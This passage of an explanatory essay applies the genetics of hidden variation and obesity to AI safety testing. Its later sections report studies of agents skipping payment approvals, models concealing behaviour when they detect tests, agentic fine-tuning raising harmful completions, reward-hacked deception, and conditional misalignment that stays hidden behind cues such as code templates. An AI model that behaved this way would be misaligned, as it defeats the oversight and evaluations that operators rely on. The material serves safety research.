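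Haldane's account of Huntington's is plausible but unproven, and *The hyperfunction theory* describes the disease only as a suggested example of a mutation that escapes selection by acting late. Selection against late-acting variants may also be stronger than one would expect from the average age of onset. *Negative Selection on BRCA1 Susceptibility Alleles Sheds Light on the Population Genetics* modelled harmful variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and found considerable selection against them across a wide range of ages of onset. One reason is that some people develop a usually late disease while they are young. If onset averaged 60 with a standard deviation of 12 years, about a tenth of cases would begin before 45. Another reason is that even weak selection can eliminate a variant in a large population.

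Theorists also dispute whether selection must weaken with adult age. *The selection force weakens with age because ageing evolves* reports that Baudisch re-examined the standard mathematical model and found that this is necessary only under restrictive assumptions about mutations. Haldane's reasoning is therefore safest for variants that do nearly all their harm after carriers have finished having children.

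### How longer lives multiply cases

A birth cohort is everyone born in the same period. The share of a cohort that develops a late-onset disease because of a variant is a product of three numbers:

share affected = share reaching the age × share carrying the variant × chance of disease in carriers who reach it

Geneticists call the last factor penetrance. Suppose that 1% of people carry a variant, that half of the carriers who reach 70 get the disease, and that 20% of the cohort reaches 70. Then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.1%, of the cohort is affected. If survival to 70 rises to 80%, the share affected rises fourfold to 0.4%, with no change in gene frequency or penetrance. Among people who reach 70, the rate is 0.5% in both cases.

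This kind of increase has a limit. Even if everyone reached 70, the variant would affect only 0.5% of the cohort. Longer lives can make a disease affect most people only if most people are already susceptible to it.

Carriers may also account for few of the cases. Suppose 5% of non-carriers who reach 70 also get the disease. The share of the cohort affected then rises from 1.1% to 4.4% as survival improves, and only about 9% of those affected are carriers. A carrier who reaches 70 is still ten times as likely as a non-carrier to get the disease, but removing the variant would prevent few cases.

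Longer lives do little to strengthen selection against a variant that acts at 70 because, unlike the famine variant, it hardly affects how many children people have. Even a variant that left its carriers with 5% fewer children would need about 14 generations, or nearly four centuries, to become half as common.

Ageing also changes conditions inside the body. *Aging as a multifactorial disorder with two stages* suggests that late-acting mutations stay latent until other changes in later life unmask them. Growing old may therefore be like entering a new environment. Researchers can still separate the effects of longer survival from those of a changed environment by comparing people of the same age who were born at different times.

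### Body weight in four British generations

Researchers have made that comparison for body weight, which they usually measure by body mass index (BMI), weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. They count adults with a BMI above 30 as obese. In England, obesity has more than tripled since the mid-1970s among both adults and children, so longer lives cannot be the main explanation.

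*Genetic risk for high body mass index before and amidst the obesity* (Wright, Davies and colleagues, 2026) covers 19,379 people of European ancestry from four studies that have followed people born in Britain in 1946, 1958, 1970 and 2000–02, with BMI measured at ages from 3 to 69. Those born in 1946 were eight when food rationing ended. Of those born in 2000–02, 20% were obese by age 11, four times the rate among children of a similar age twenty years earlier.

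The researchers gave each person a polygenic index, a score that adds up the estimated effects of many gene variants. Their main index used 505 variants that a separate study of about half a million British adults had linked to BMI. The scores were similarly distributed in all four groups, so any change in how strongly they predicted weight could not be due to a change in how common the variants were. The table shows how much higher BMI was for each additional standard deviation on the index. For ages 10–11, it shows this difference at the 10th and 90th centiles, near the light and heavy ends of each group.

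| Year of birth | Age 10–11, 10th centile | Age 10–11, 90th centile | Age 16, average | Age 42, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 1958 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 1970 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| 2000–02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.90 | not yet reached |

At age 16 the effect was about the same in the three older groups and nearly twice as large in the youngest. For someone 1.70 metres tall, it was about 1.3 kg in the 1946 group and 2.6 kg in the youngest. The increase was largest among the heaviest children. The effect differed among the three older groups only in adulthood, when their average weights had also begun to diverge.

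However, the index did not clearly explain a larger share of the differences in BMI. At the age when it predicted best, it explained 5.4% of the variance in the 1946 group and 4.3% in the youngest. The genes' effect could grow without their share growing because BMI had become more variable overall. If the modern environment doubled the effect of every influence on weight, genetic or not, the gap between high and low scorers would double and the genetic share would stay the same. Wright and colleagues mention this interpretation and do not rule it out. A more accurate index, based on more than five million people, explained a larger share in the youngest group than in the others, which suggests that the genetic share may have grown somewhat.

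The variants also affected weight in the older groups. Among people who spent their early childhood under rationing, those with high scores were already heavier. The later environment amplified this difference, so this is at most a partial case of cryptic variation.

The study has other weaknesses. It had genetic data for only 32% to 51% of eligible participants, depending on the group, and heavier people were more likely to drop out, although weighting the sample for missing people gave similar results. Year of birth also stands in for everything that changed over time, including food, exercise and upbringing. Some of the genetic effect may come from parents, because a mother's variants can affect how she feeds her child even if the child does not inherit them.

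A Swedish study of about 2,000 pairs of twins and 115,000 siblings born between 1951 and 1983 also found that genetic differences in BMI at age 18 were larger among those born later (cited in Llewellyn and Fildes, 2017, *Behavioural Susceptibility Theory*). Llewellyn and Fildes describe a possible mechanism, proposed by the psychologist Jane Wardle, in which genes affect weight partly through appetite. In experiments reported in 1968, obese adults ate more than others when the food was very tasty but not when it was bland. In a later study of infant twins, pairs that differed in appetite had diverged in weight by about 1 kg, or 10%, by 15 months. A strong appetite would affect weight less where food is scarce or bland than where tasty food is always available.

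### The FTO gene in older Swedish men

In *The common FTO variant rs9939609 is not associated with BMI*, Jacobsson, Risérus and colleagues (2009) studied about 1,150 men from Uppsala who grew up before the obesity epidemic. The men were born in 1920–24 and examined up to five times between the ages of 50 and 82. The variant, in the gene FTO, had been linked to obesity in many populations, where people with two copies weigh about 3 kg more than people with none. Among the Uppsala men, the study found no significant association between the variant and BMI at any age.

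The study was too small to show that the variant had no effect. At 50, men with two copies were on average 1.2 kg heavier than men with none, a difference in the expected direction but smaller than usual. Each copy was associated with 29% higher odds of obesity, but that comparison included only 54 obese men, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 13% lower odds to 93% higher. If the odds multiply with each copy, the estimate implies 67% higher odds for men with two, not far from what other studies had found. The researchers also had DNA only from men examined at 70 or 77, so the data excluded any who had died by then, perhaps including some of the heaviest.

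Jacobsson and colleagues also found that the variant's effect depended on physical activity. Each copy was associated with a BMI 0.33 higher in sedentary men and 0.29 lower in athletic men. The difference between activity groups was only just significant, and the effect was not significant within any one group. Wright and colleagues found that a variant in the same gene had its largest effect in their youngest group, but their estimates were also too imprecise to be sure. The variant probably mattered less in leaner populations, but neither study shows that it ever had no effect.

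### Gibson's hypothesis about modern life

In 2009 the geneticist Greg Gibson proposed a broader explanation for the rise of common diseases such as diabetes and asthma. He argued that selection had canalized human traits such as blood sugar control over a very long time, and that modern life then changed diet, hygiene, exposure to infection, sleep and stress faster than selection could respond. In his account, these changes overwhelmed the buffering and released hidden variation, a process he called decanalization. As in the straight-line model, many more people could then pass a disease threshold even if the average did not move.

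Many of the variants linked to disease are ancestral, meaning that the protective version arose later, in the human lineage. *Lessons from Model Organisms* presents this as support for Gibson, because it suggests that people did not become susceptible through harmful new mutations. The evidence fits Gibson's account, but it would also fit any account in which old variants became harmful in new conditions, whether or not a buffer had ever hidden them.

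A direct test would compare the effects of genetic differences between people under modern and ancestral conditions, but *A simulation study of gene-by-environment interactions in GWAS implies ample hidden effects* points out that nobody knows how heritable these traits were under ancestral lifestyles. Paaby and Gibson themselves write that the evolutionary role of canalization is very hard to prove and that studies of variance in specific gene–environment combinations have generally found nothing. They still expect that many small interactions could add up to a large effect in people with both high genetic risk and poor diets.

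Gibson later looked for this effect in people living today. Nagpal, Tandon and Gibson (2022), in *Canalization of the Polygenic Risk for Common Diseases and Traits*, examined 408,925 British people, ten measures of health, weight and education, and 151 exposures such as diet, exercise and family background. For each exposure, they split people into two groups and compared how often a condition occurred at each level of genetic risk. Left- and right-handed people had the same obesity rates at every level. People who ate a lot of beef were 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to be obese, whatever their genetic risk. Slow and brisk walkers had similar obesity rates when their genetic risk was very low, but at higher genetic risk the gap between them reached up to 30 points.

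About a fifth of the comparisons had a gap that grew steadily with genetic risk, but that alone does not show decanalization. If a bad environment raises everyone's risk by half, a 10% risk becomes 15% and a 40% risk becomes 60%, so the gap between environments is 5 points for the first person and 20 for the second without any loss of buffering. After adjusting for this, Nagpal and colleagues found more cases of decanalization for BMI, but for waist-to-hip ratio they found more cases in which genes mattered less than expected. The data therefore do not support a general loss of buffering. All the participants lived in modern Britain, so the study could not compare modern conditions with ancestral ones. Some habits, such as walking slowly, may also be a result of illness or weight.

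Applying this to schizophrenia is more speculative. *Decanalization mediating gene-environment interactions in schizophrenia and other psychiatric disorders* (Burrows and Hannan, 2013) describes the idea that the human brain is especially vulnerable because it evolved its present form recently and needs particular experiences at particular ages to develop normally. Known risk factors include city life, vitamin D deficiency and infections during the mother's pregnancy, and stress and cannabis in adolescence. On this account, these factors push brain development outside its buffered range and expose hidden variants.

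Burrows and Hannan's best experimental example is a mouse bred to lack the gene PLC-β1. These mice showed schizophrenia-like behaviours, which were most pronounced in ordinary bare cages, and some were absent in those raised in more stimulating surroundings. This shows that the environment can change the effect of a missing gene, but not that common variants in people were once silent and now cause schizophrenia. Burrows and Hannan acknowledge that simple models probably cannot capture how the disorder develops, and infections or vitamin deficiency might harm brain development regardless of a person's genes.

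### Other ways a disease can become common

Better diagnosis can make a disease look more common when it is not. If 0.4% of people have always had a disease and doctors used to recognise a quarter of the cases, recognising all of them would raise the recorded rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, as longer survival did in the earlier example. This is a serious possibility for psychiatric disorders, whose definitions have changed, and for dementia, which families often used to mistake for normal ageing. The problem hardly applies to BMI, since researchers calculate it from height and weight, although people reported their own measurements at some ages in the British studies.

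A shift in the average is another possibility. The Swedish men had an average BMI of 24.8 at age 50, with a standard deviation of 2.9. If their BMIs followed a bell curve, 3.7% of them would be obese, with a BMI above 30, and 1.5% would be underweight, with a BMI below 18.5. If the average rose by 3 and the spread stayed the same, 22% would be obese and almost none would be underweight. If the spread doubled and the average stayed the same, a similar share would be obese (19%), but 14% would be underweight.

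Obesity in England fits neither pattern well. Wright and colleagues note that the share of people who are underweight has hardly changed, while the median has risen modestly and the upper end a great deal. A symmetric release of hidden differences would have made many more people thin. The data look more like those of a population in which nearly everyone who responds strongly to the modern environment gains weight.

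Old variants that were never hidden could also have become harmful. Evolutionary mismatch is the idea that bodies adapted to past conditions do badly in present ones. A *Correction* (2025) to an article on mismatch describes variants that selection made common because they were useful. When conditions change quickly, these variants may cause disease and remain common until selection removes them. Genes that are identical in everyone can also contribute to disease.

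### What each process predicts

If either process operated in another population and the only change was that more members reached a revealing condition, cases should increase in proportion to the number who reached it. The rate among those members should stay the same, and the increase should stop once everyone has reached the condition. Someone could forecast the total quite well from the rate among the first members to reach it, provided that they were typical of the rest.

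If the environment changes so that the same differences matter more, an early forecast would be too low. The rate would rise even among members of the same age in the same situation, and members who used to be nearly alike would move apart. A shift in the average alone would not change the gaps between them.

Both processes can operate at once. Suppose 1% of people carry a variant, survival to the relevant age rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of disease among carriers who reach that age rises from 10% to 30%. The share of a birth cohort affected then rises twelvefold, from 0.02% to 0.24%. Longer survival accounts for a factor of four and the changed environment for a factor of three, but comparing people of the same age would show only the threefold increase.

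## What would count as a hidden disposition in an AI model

To test whether AI models differ in hidden ways, researchers first have to define which trait to measure and which systems make up the population. Researchers could compare body weight across four generations because a kilogram meant the same in 1946 as in 2002 and it was clear who belonged to each generation. A good chat assistant can also turn into a bad agent for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with hidden differences between models.

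### Tendencies, abilities, acts and words

Suppose an AI agent pays an invoice without the approval that company rules require. That is a single act, whereas a disposition is a tendency, which we can express as the rate at which the agent would skip approval over many runs in stated circumstances. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent might ask for approval ninety-nine times and skip it once. One violation is therefore weak evidence of a strong tendency. A clean record doesn't rule out a weak tendency, because an agent that skips approval 1% of the time would still complete 300 test runs without a violation about one time in twenty.

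The definition of a disposition includes the circumstances in which it appears. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives or receiving money. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of preferences hardly changed, but on average 61% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of these contexts. Asking with no task was one of the more unusual contexts, so it was not a neutral baseline. "Honest" is therefore too vague to be a disposition in this sense, but "skips approval in 1% of runs when the invoice is overdue and the manager is away" is specific enough to test.

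A capability is what a system can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more capability generally helps with a task, while a tendency can be too weak or too strong. They give the example of choosing between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot. They model the chance of success as proportional to

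σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside that range, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the tendency can never be too strong, u is infinite, the second factor equals 1, and the formula reduces to a standard one for capabilities.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push six families of models towards more or less of four tendencies, including risk aversion. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, so tendencies are measurable. None of the four concerned power, but a follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, includes a need for power among its 28 tendencies. Psychologists distinguish this need from valuing power as an ideal, but the researchers say nobody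 has shown that the distinction holds for AI. So far they have checked only whether a second language model's labels for their multiple-choice questions match the first model's intended labels. The labels matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level on 83.2%.

Ability and tendency are easy to confuse in tests of misconduct, because harm requires both an attempt and the skill to complete it. For example, an agent that is willing to steal will look honest if it can't use the payment system.

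A model's statements about its values are also a poor substitute for observing its conduct. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' answers to a standard values questionnaire correlated only weakly with the actions they chose in written scenarios (r = 0.3, compared with 0.4 for people). Words and actions can conflict even within a single turn. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal, so anyone who read only the text would have counted those cases as safe.

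Agents' reports on their own work leave out even more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agent's final message referred to about one action in eleven. That need not be dishonest, since a useful summary leaves out most of the files an agent opened. But researchers do have to score an agent from the log of its tool calls, which the surrounding software records automatically.

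### What varies, and what passes on

Biologists know what an individual is and how it inherits its genes, but for AI, "the population" could mean successive versions of a model, its fine-tuned variants, the same model under different instructions, or the thousands of copies running at once.

A model's weights are the closest thing it has to genes. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a family tree in which every model except the original starts with the weights of one parent, which are then changed by training on a new task. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of the models, such as their licences, languages and tasks.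 Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike than parent and child. This is because developers tend to make the same kinds of changes, whereas genetic mutations are mostly haphazard. Whether families also share dispositions remains to be tested.

Models with no common ancestor may also resemble each other because they were trained on the same set of example tasks or because one was distilled from the other. Researchers who looked only at ancestry would treat the resemblance as coincidence.

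A system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer places before the conversation, is better treated as part of the environment, since anyone can swap it without changing the weights and researchers can run every model under every prompt. Running copies of a model are like clones, which start out identical and differ only through chance and what happens to them. In *OpenLife* (2026), six long-running agents, including two pairs on the same underlying model, became easier to tell apart by their writing over time. However, the researchers made several changes during the run and say they can't cleanly separate spontaneous development from the effects of one of those changes. If companies began copying an agent's accumulated memory into new agents, memory would become a second route of inheritance alongside the weights.

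Model versions and fine-tuned variants are therefore the most useful population for testing the variation premise, and they do differ, at least in text. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses millions of ratings that models gave to words, such as how pleasant or masculine a word seems. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from consistent quirks of particular models, after removing general agreement, overall bias and noise. Rating words is very different from misusing money, but these quirks show that models are not interchangeable.

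### Six readings of one observation

Suppose a model refuses in every chat test to help anyone get around a payment approval. A company then gives it a payment tool, and it skips the approval in 30 of 100 runs. There are at least six possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

The model may always have differed from others in a way that chat did not show. If so, other models with equally clean chat records should vary widely as agents, with some skipping approval often and others almost never. Each model's rate should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test. An earlier version of the model should also skip approval when given the same tool.

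Alternatively, having tools may make every model less restrained. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a gap between safety in text and safety in tool use in every model they tested. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found the same in five openly available models from different developers. They wrote each harmful request in matched versions, one for chat and others for a model with tools such as a wire transfer. Under ordinary prompting, each model made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat. An internal signal linked to refusal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and a weak signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. That suggests a common cause, but only a partial one, because most unsafe calls remained in four of the models when the researchers restored the signal to its chat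 level.

The range from 10% to 52% also allows for large differences between models. And the tool versions named specific tools, so their wording differed from that of the chat versions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the gap to tool access itself.

A third possibility is that agent training created the disposition after the chat tests. If so, the version from just before that training should behave well even with tools. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on harmless examples of web navigation. One of Meta's Llama models completed 24% of harmful web tasks before the training and 62% after it. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a larger Llama model leaked information in 4.6% of simulated scenarios at the start. The rate rose to about 24% after training on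 examples of tool use, whether they included harmful actions or had been filtered to remove them, and to 15.5% after training on examples that were harmless from the outset.

The version before agent training may also have been willing to carry out harmful tasks but unable to. If so, misconduct should rise along with success at harmless tasks, and the earlier version should try and fail rather than refuse. The figures from Hahm and colleagues allow a rough separation of the effects of fewer refusals and fewer failures, assuming every harmful task ends in completion, refusal or failure. Llama's completion rate rose by 38 points while its refusals fell by 24, so about 14 points came from failing less often. For Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model, completions rose from 14% to 57% even though refusals also rose, from 3% to 13%, so the entire increase came from failing less often. The same training seems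 to have weakened Llama's restraint and given Qwen an ability it had lacked.

Deliberate concealment would mean that training had produced a model that detects when it is probably being tested and behaves better in those cases. Its behavior should then depend on signs that it is being observed, whatever tools it has. For example, it would misbehave in a chat that seemed private and behave well in an agent test that looked staged. Training can create such a pattern, since experiments have produced models that misbehave only when their input contains certain cues. Misconduct does not require concealment, however. The models in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* leaked more after training but showed no scheming in separate tests, although such tests can miss it.

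Finally, the agent may have made a mistake, for example by misreading a date and concluding that the invoice already had approval. Errors should turn up in harmless tasks too, and they should sometimes hurt the agent's side and sometimes help it. Clearer records should reduce them. They also become more frequent as an agent does more. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models sets of public-service records, such as ward staffing tables, and told them to see what needed doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the pending problems in 87% of its runs. It was also the only model whose files contradicted the records, which happened in 35% of its runs. The other nine models could hardly make such mistakes, because they rarely wrote anything of substance.

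### If every model reacted in the same way

Only the explanation based on old differences between models is cryptic variation in the biologist's sense. Suppose twenty models never skip an approval in chat, but each skips it in exactly 30% of runs once it has a payment tool. The behaviour was hidden in chat, and every company that uses any of the models has the problem. But the models don't differ from one another in either setting. All twenty have the same sloping reaction norm, which makes this plasticity.

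If six of the twenty models instead skip approval every time and the other fourteen never do, the average is again 30%, and chat again shows no difference between the models. This time the tool has exposed a difference that already existed.

In the uniform case, testing one model is enough to learn about all of them, but buyers can't find a safer model and developers can't improve matters by retiring the worst. Either developers have to change how they train models, or companies have to change what tools they give the models. In the mixed case, choosing carefully among the twenty solves the problem, but a company that tests one model learns little about the next.

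Agent training that creates a disposition corresponds to new mutation, and plain error corresponds to noise. Concealment has no close parallel among the flies and yeast, because their genes do not respond to being studied. A missing capability is harder to classify. If models behave differently after gaining the same ability, the ability has revealed an older difference between them, but if they all behave alike, the change is another shared response.

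### A study that could tell them apart

A researcher would need many model variants and a set of tasks in two matched versions, one in the chat setting and one in the agentic setting. Each variant would attempt each version many times. The researcher would compare how much the variants differ in each setting and whether they rank in the same order in both. A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree, from 1 when they match, through 0 when they are unrelated, to −1 when one reverses the other. Running the same agentic tasks on the models as they were before agent training would show whether the behaviour is older than that training.

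The table below gives invented figures for six imaginary models. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 runs in which a model skips an approval. The last column shows what the agentic results would be if every model had responded alike.

| Invented model | Chat | Agentic | Agentic, version before agent training | Agentic, if the response were shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 22 | 20 | 16.5 |
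| B | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 16.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 41 | 38 | 16.9 |
| D | 1.1 | 2 | 3 | 17.1 |
| E | 1.3 | 30 | 29 | 17.3 |
| F | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Average | 1.0 | 17 | 16.5 | 17 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 0.4 |
| Rank correlation with chat | | −0.03 | −0.03 | 1 |

In the agentic column, the average has risen from 1% to 17% and the standard deviation has grown about fortyfold. The models' order in chat does not predict which will be worst. The versions from before agent training behave almost the same as the trained ones, so the training did not create the differences. This pattern is what cryptic variation would look like. If the earlier versions had stayed near 1%, the training would be the likely cause, provided they could do the harmless version of each task. In the last column, the average has risen by the same amount, but the models remain as close together as in chat. Real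 data would be less tidy, since chance alone would move each figure in that column by about a point.

Chance matters even more in the chat column. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 1%, it produces a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, nearly as large as the 0.4 in the table. The order of the models in that column may therefore be due to chance, which a researcher could check by running the chat tests again. If the order did not match the first, a low correlation with agentic behaviour would show that chat tests of this size can't rank the models, though larger ones might.

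As with disease risk, a small gap in percentages can also widen when every model responds to a new setting in the same way. If access to tools multiplies every model's odds of skipping approval by 100, rates of 0.1% and 1% in chat become about 9% and 50%. The models stay in the same order, so a long enough chat test would have identified the worse one. Researchers should therefore look at the spread in both percentages and odds, along with the rank correlation.

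It is also possible to read too much into changes in how models rank across contexts. Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write on 100 topics in five contexts and scored the texts for emotion and personality. The order of the models changed across contexts on every measure, and the agreement score averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the typical difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, so these changes had little practical importance.

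Existing experiments only partly make the chat-and-agent comparison. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, ranking the five models by how often they refused harmful requests in chat and by how rarely they made unsafe tool calls gives a correlation of −0.1, so chat refusals did not predict safety with tools. But the models already differed in chat, where they refused between 44% and 76% of the requests, so differences between them were visible before they had tools, even though the safest model in chat was not the safest with tools. The safest model with tools, Cohere's Command R, used one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called tools on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate of harm partly reflects how rarely it used tools at all.

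Kozachek and Srivastava compared ten models acting as agents in an empty workspace and in one containing public-service records. In the workspace with records, nothing changed except through the agent's own actions, so differences in conduct had to come from the model, the prompt or chance. (Simulated societies of agents lack this advantage, because each agent also reacts to the others.) The share of open-ended runs in which a model produced a document or set itself a task averaged 16.0% in the empty workspace and 18.7% with records. Some models' shares rose and others' fell, by up to 21.6 points, but the models' order largely held, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation was only 0.19 for whether a model read the available files before acting, though the empty workspace had just two files to read. Testing the limits of the environment, a potentially worrying behaviour, fell by 60%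 when there were records to work on, which suggests that a richer setting can suppress a tendency as well as bring one out.

A full study would need far more than six models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its estimates of the variance between six models are very uncertain. If the true values follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from six models runs from about 0.4 to 6 times the estimate. With sixty models, the interval narrows to about 0.7 to 1.5 times the estimate. Those sixty models would have to come from many families, because variants of the same parent may share dispositions.

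To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could add harmless tasks of equal difficulty, which would expose errors and missing abilities, and vary the signs that a run is a test within each setting, which would help detect concealment. Earlier versions of the model are the hardest part to obtain. Kozachek and Srivastava had to use a newer model for their last 600 trials because their provider had stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4. Developers can make much finer comparisons because they keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measured a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family at successive stages of reinforcement learning. Deception in tasks with tools became more common in a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests, and less common in the ordinary version.

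### Agents left without a task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* provides some of the clearest evidence that models differ from one another when they have freedom. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, telling each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and each cycle after the first started from the agent's closing notes on the previous one. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, who replied briefly, but it could not act on anything outside this setup.

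The 18 runs fell into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four, it ran experiments on itself, such as predicting its own next action and checking whether it was right. In the other seven, it considered philosophical questions about its own nature. GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 each kept to a single pattern. Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each split between experiments and philosophy, and Grok 4 showed a different pattern in every run.

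With only three runs per model, some of this consistency could be luck. But if the 18 labels were assigned to the models at random, three or more models would get the same label on all their runs only about 1% of the time, so the differences between models are probably real. The sampling settings complicate the comparison. Szeider ran the models at slightly different temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are. All the temperatures were low, which tends to make repeated runs alike. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because Grok ran at zero, the same as GPT-5, and still varied. Szeider also chose the three categories after seeing the runs, and another reader might have defined them differently.

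The public-service study also included "Do what you want" among its open-ended prompts, but the results were very different. In 80% of open-ended runs, the agents wrote no file and ran out of turns or time. Those were mostly smaller models, and their software did not feed notes from one cycle into the next. A model's apparent natural inclination may therefore depend partly on the program around it.

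None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running beyond the end of its session, but they also had no money, access to other systems or authority over anyone that they could have misused. The experiment had no matched chat condition, so it can't show whether a few well-chosen questions would have revealed the same differences.

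## Whether safety training hides behaviour instead of removing it

Researchers can't easily tell whether chat conceals an ordinary model's dispositions, because nobody knows in advance what those dispositions are. They can get around this by giving a model a bad tendency on purpose, applying the remedies that developers use, and checking whether the usual tests still detect the tendency.

### How narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour

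*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 discovery by some of the same researchers. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Such broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

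Even in those first experiments, the share of misaligned answers, meaning answers at odds with human values, rose from 20% to 65% when a question resembled a coding task. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts how a model behaves in general and teaches it to behave differently when certain features appear, such as a code template. They call bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains such cues "conditional misalignment". A remedy could undo the general shift and leave the conditional behaviour in place, so they tested three common remedies to see whether this happens.

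### Diluting the bad examples

One remedy is to mix bad examples with a larger number of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues generated 6,000 recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other dishes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and a sea-themed version of each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned.

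GPT-4o trained on data containing 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt involved a user bored on a fishing trip. The rate was 4.3% for a prompt about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about choosing guests for a seafood dinner party. Only 100 answers were sampled per question, so 1.4% is one or two replies. The misalignment was less hidden in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

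The effect was much larger when the good and bad examples had nothing in common. In another experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Their cue was a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The questions stayed the same and had nothing to do with programming.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding prompt |
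|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When ordinary chat made up 10% of the training data, GPT-4o looked almost clean on the standard questions. Raising that share to 80% barely changed its answers under the coding prompt. A developer who relied on the standard questions could not have told the two mixes apart.

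The cue did not have to match the training data exactly. Telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though less than a code template did. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, and also when they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice. In that case the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

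The average also hid the fact that a smaller share of insecure code in the training data did not always mean fewer misaligned answers to a given question. When asked what one thing it would wish for, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often at intermediate shares, and less often at higher ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and chance does not explain the pattern.

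### Good training after bad

Another remedy is to train the model on good examples after the bad ones, which is closer to what people usually mean by safety training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

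That difference is real but very small. Three models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, all to two of the questions. The same prompt had drawn misaligned answers 25% of the time from the model trained on 90% insecure code. If the model trained on insecure code alone started at about that rate, 10,000 chat examples reduced the behaviour about sixtyfold even when the cue was present. Chat training seems to have removed most of the behaviour, whereas mixing mainly hid it.

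A plausible reason is that mixed training gives the model good and bad examples at the same time, and the easiest way to fit both is to learn when each applies. Later training on chat alone offers no reward for keeping the bad behaviour, so the model may partly lose it. But the researchers tried only a few cues, all related to code, and a different cue might have brought out more of the bad behaviour.

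In an Anthropic experiment, safety training on chat-like prompts removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but much of it persisted on agentic tasks.

### Giving the bad behaviour an excuse

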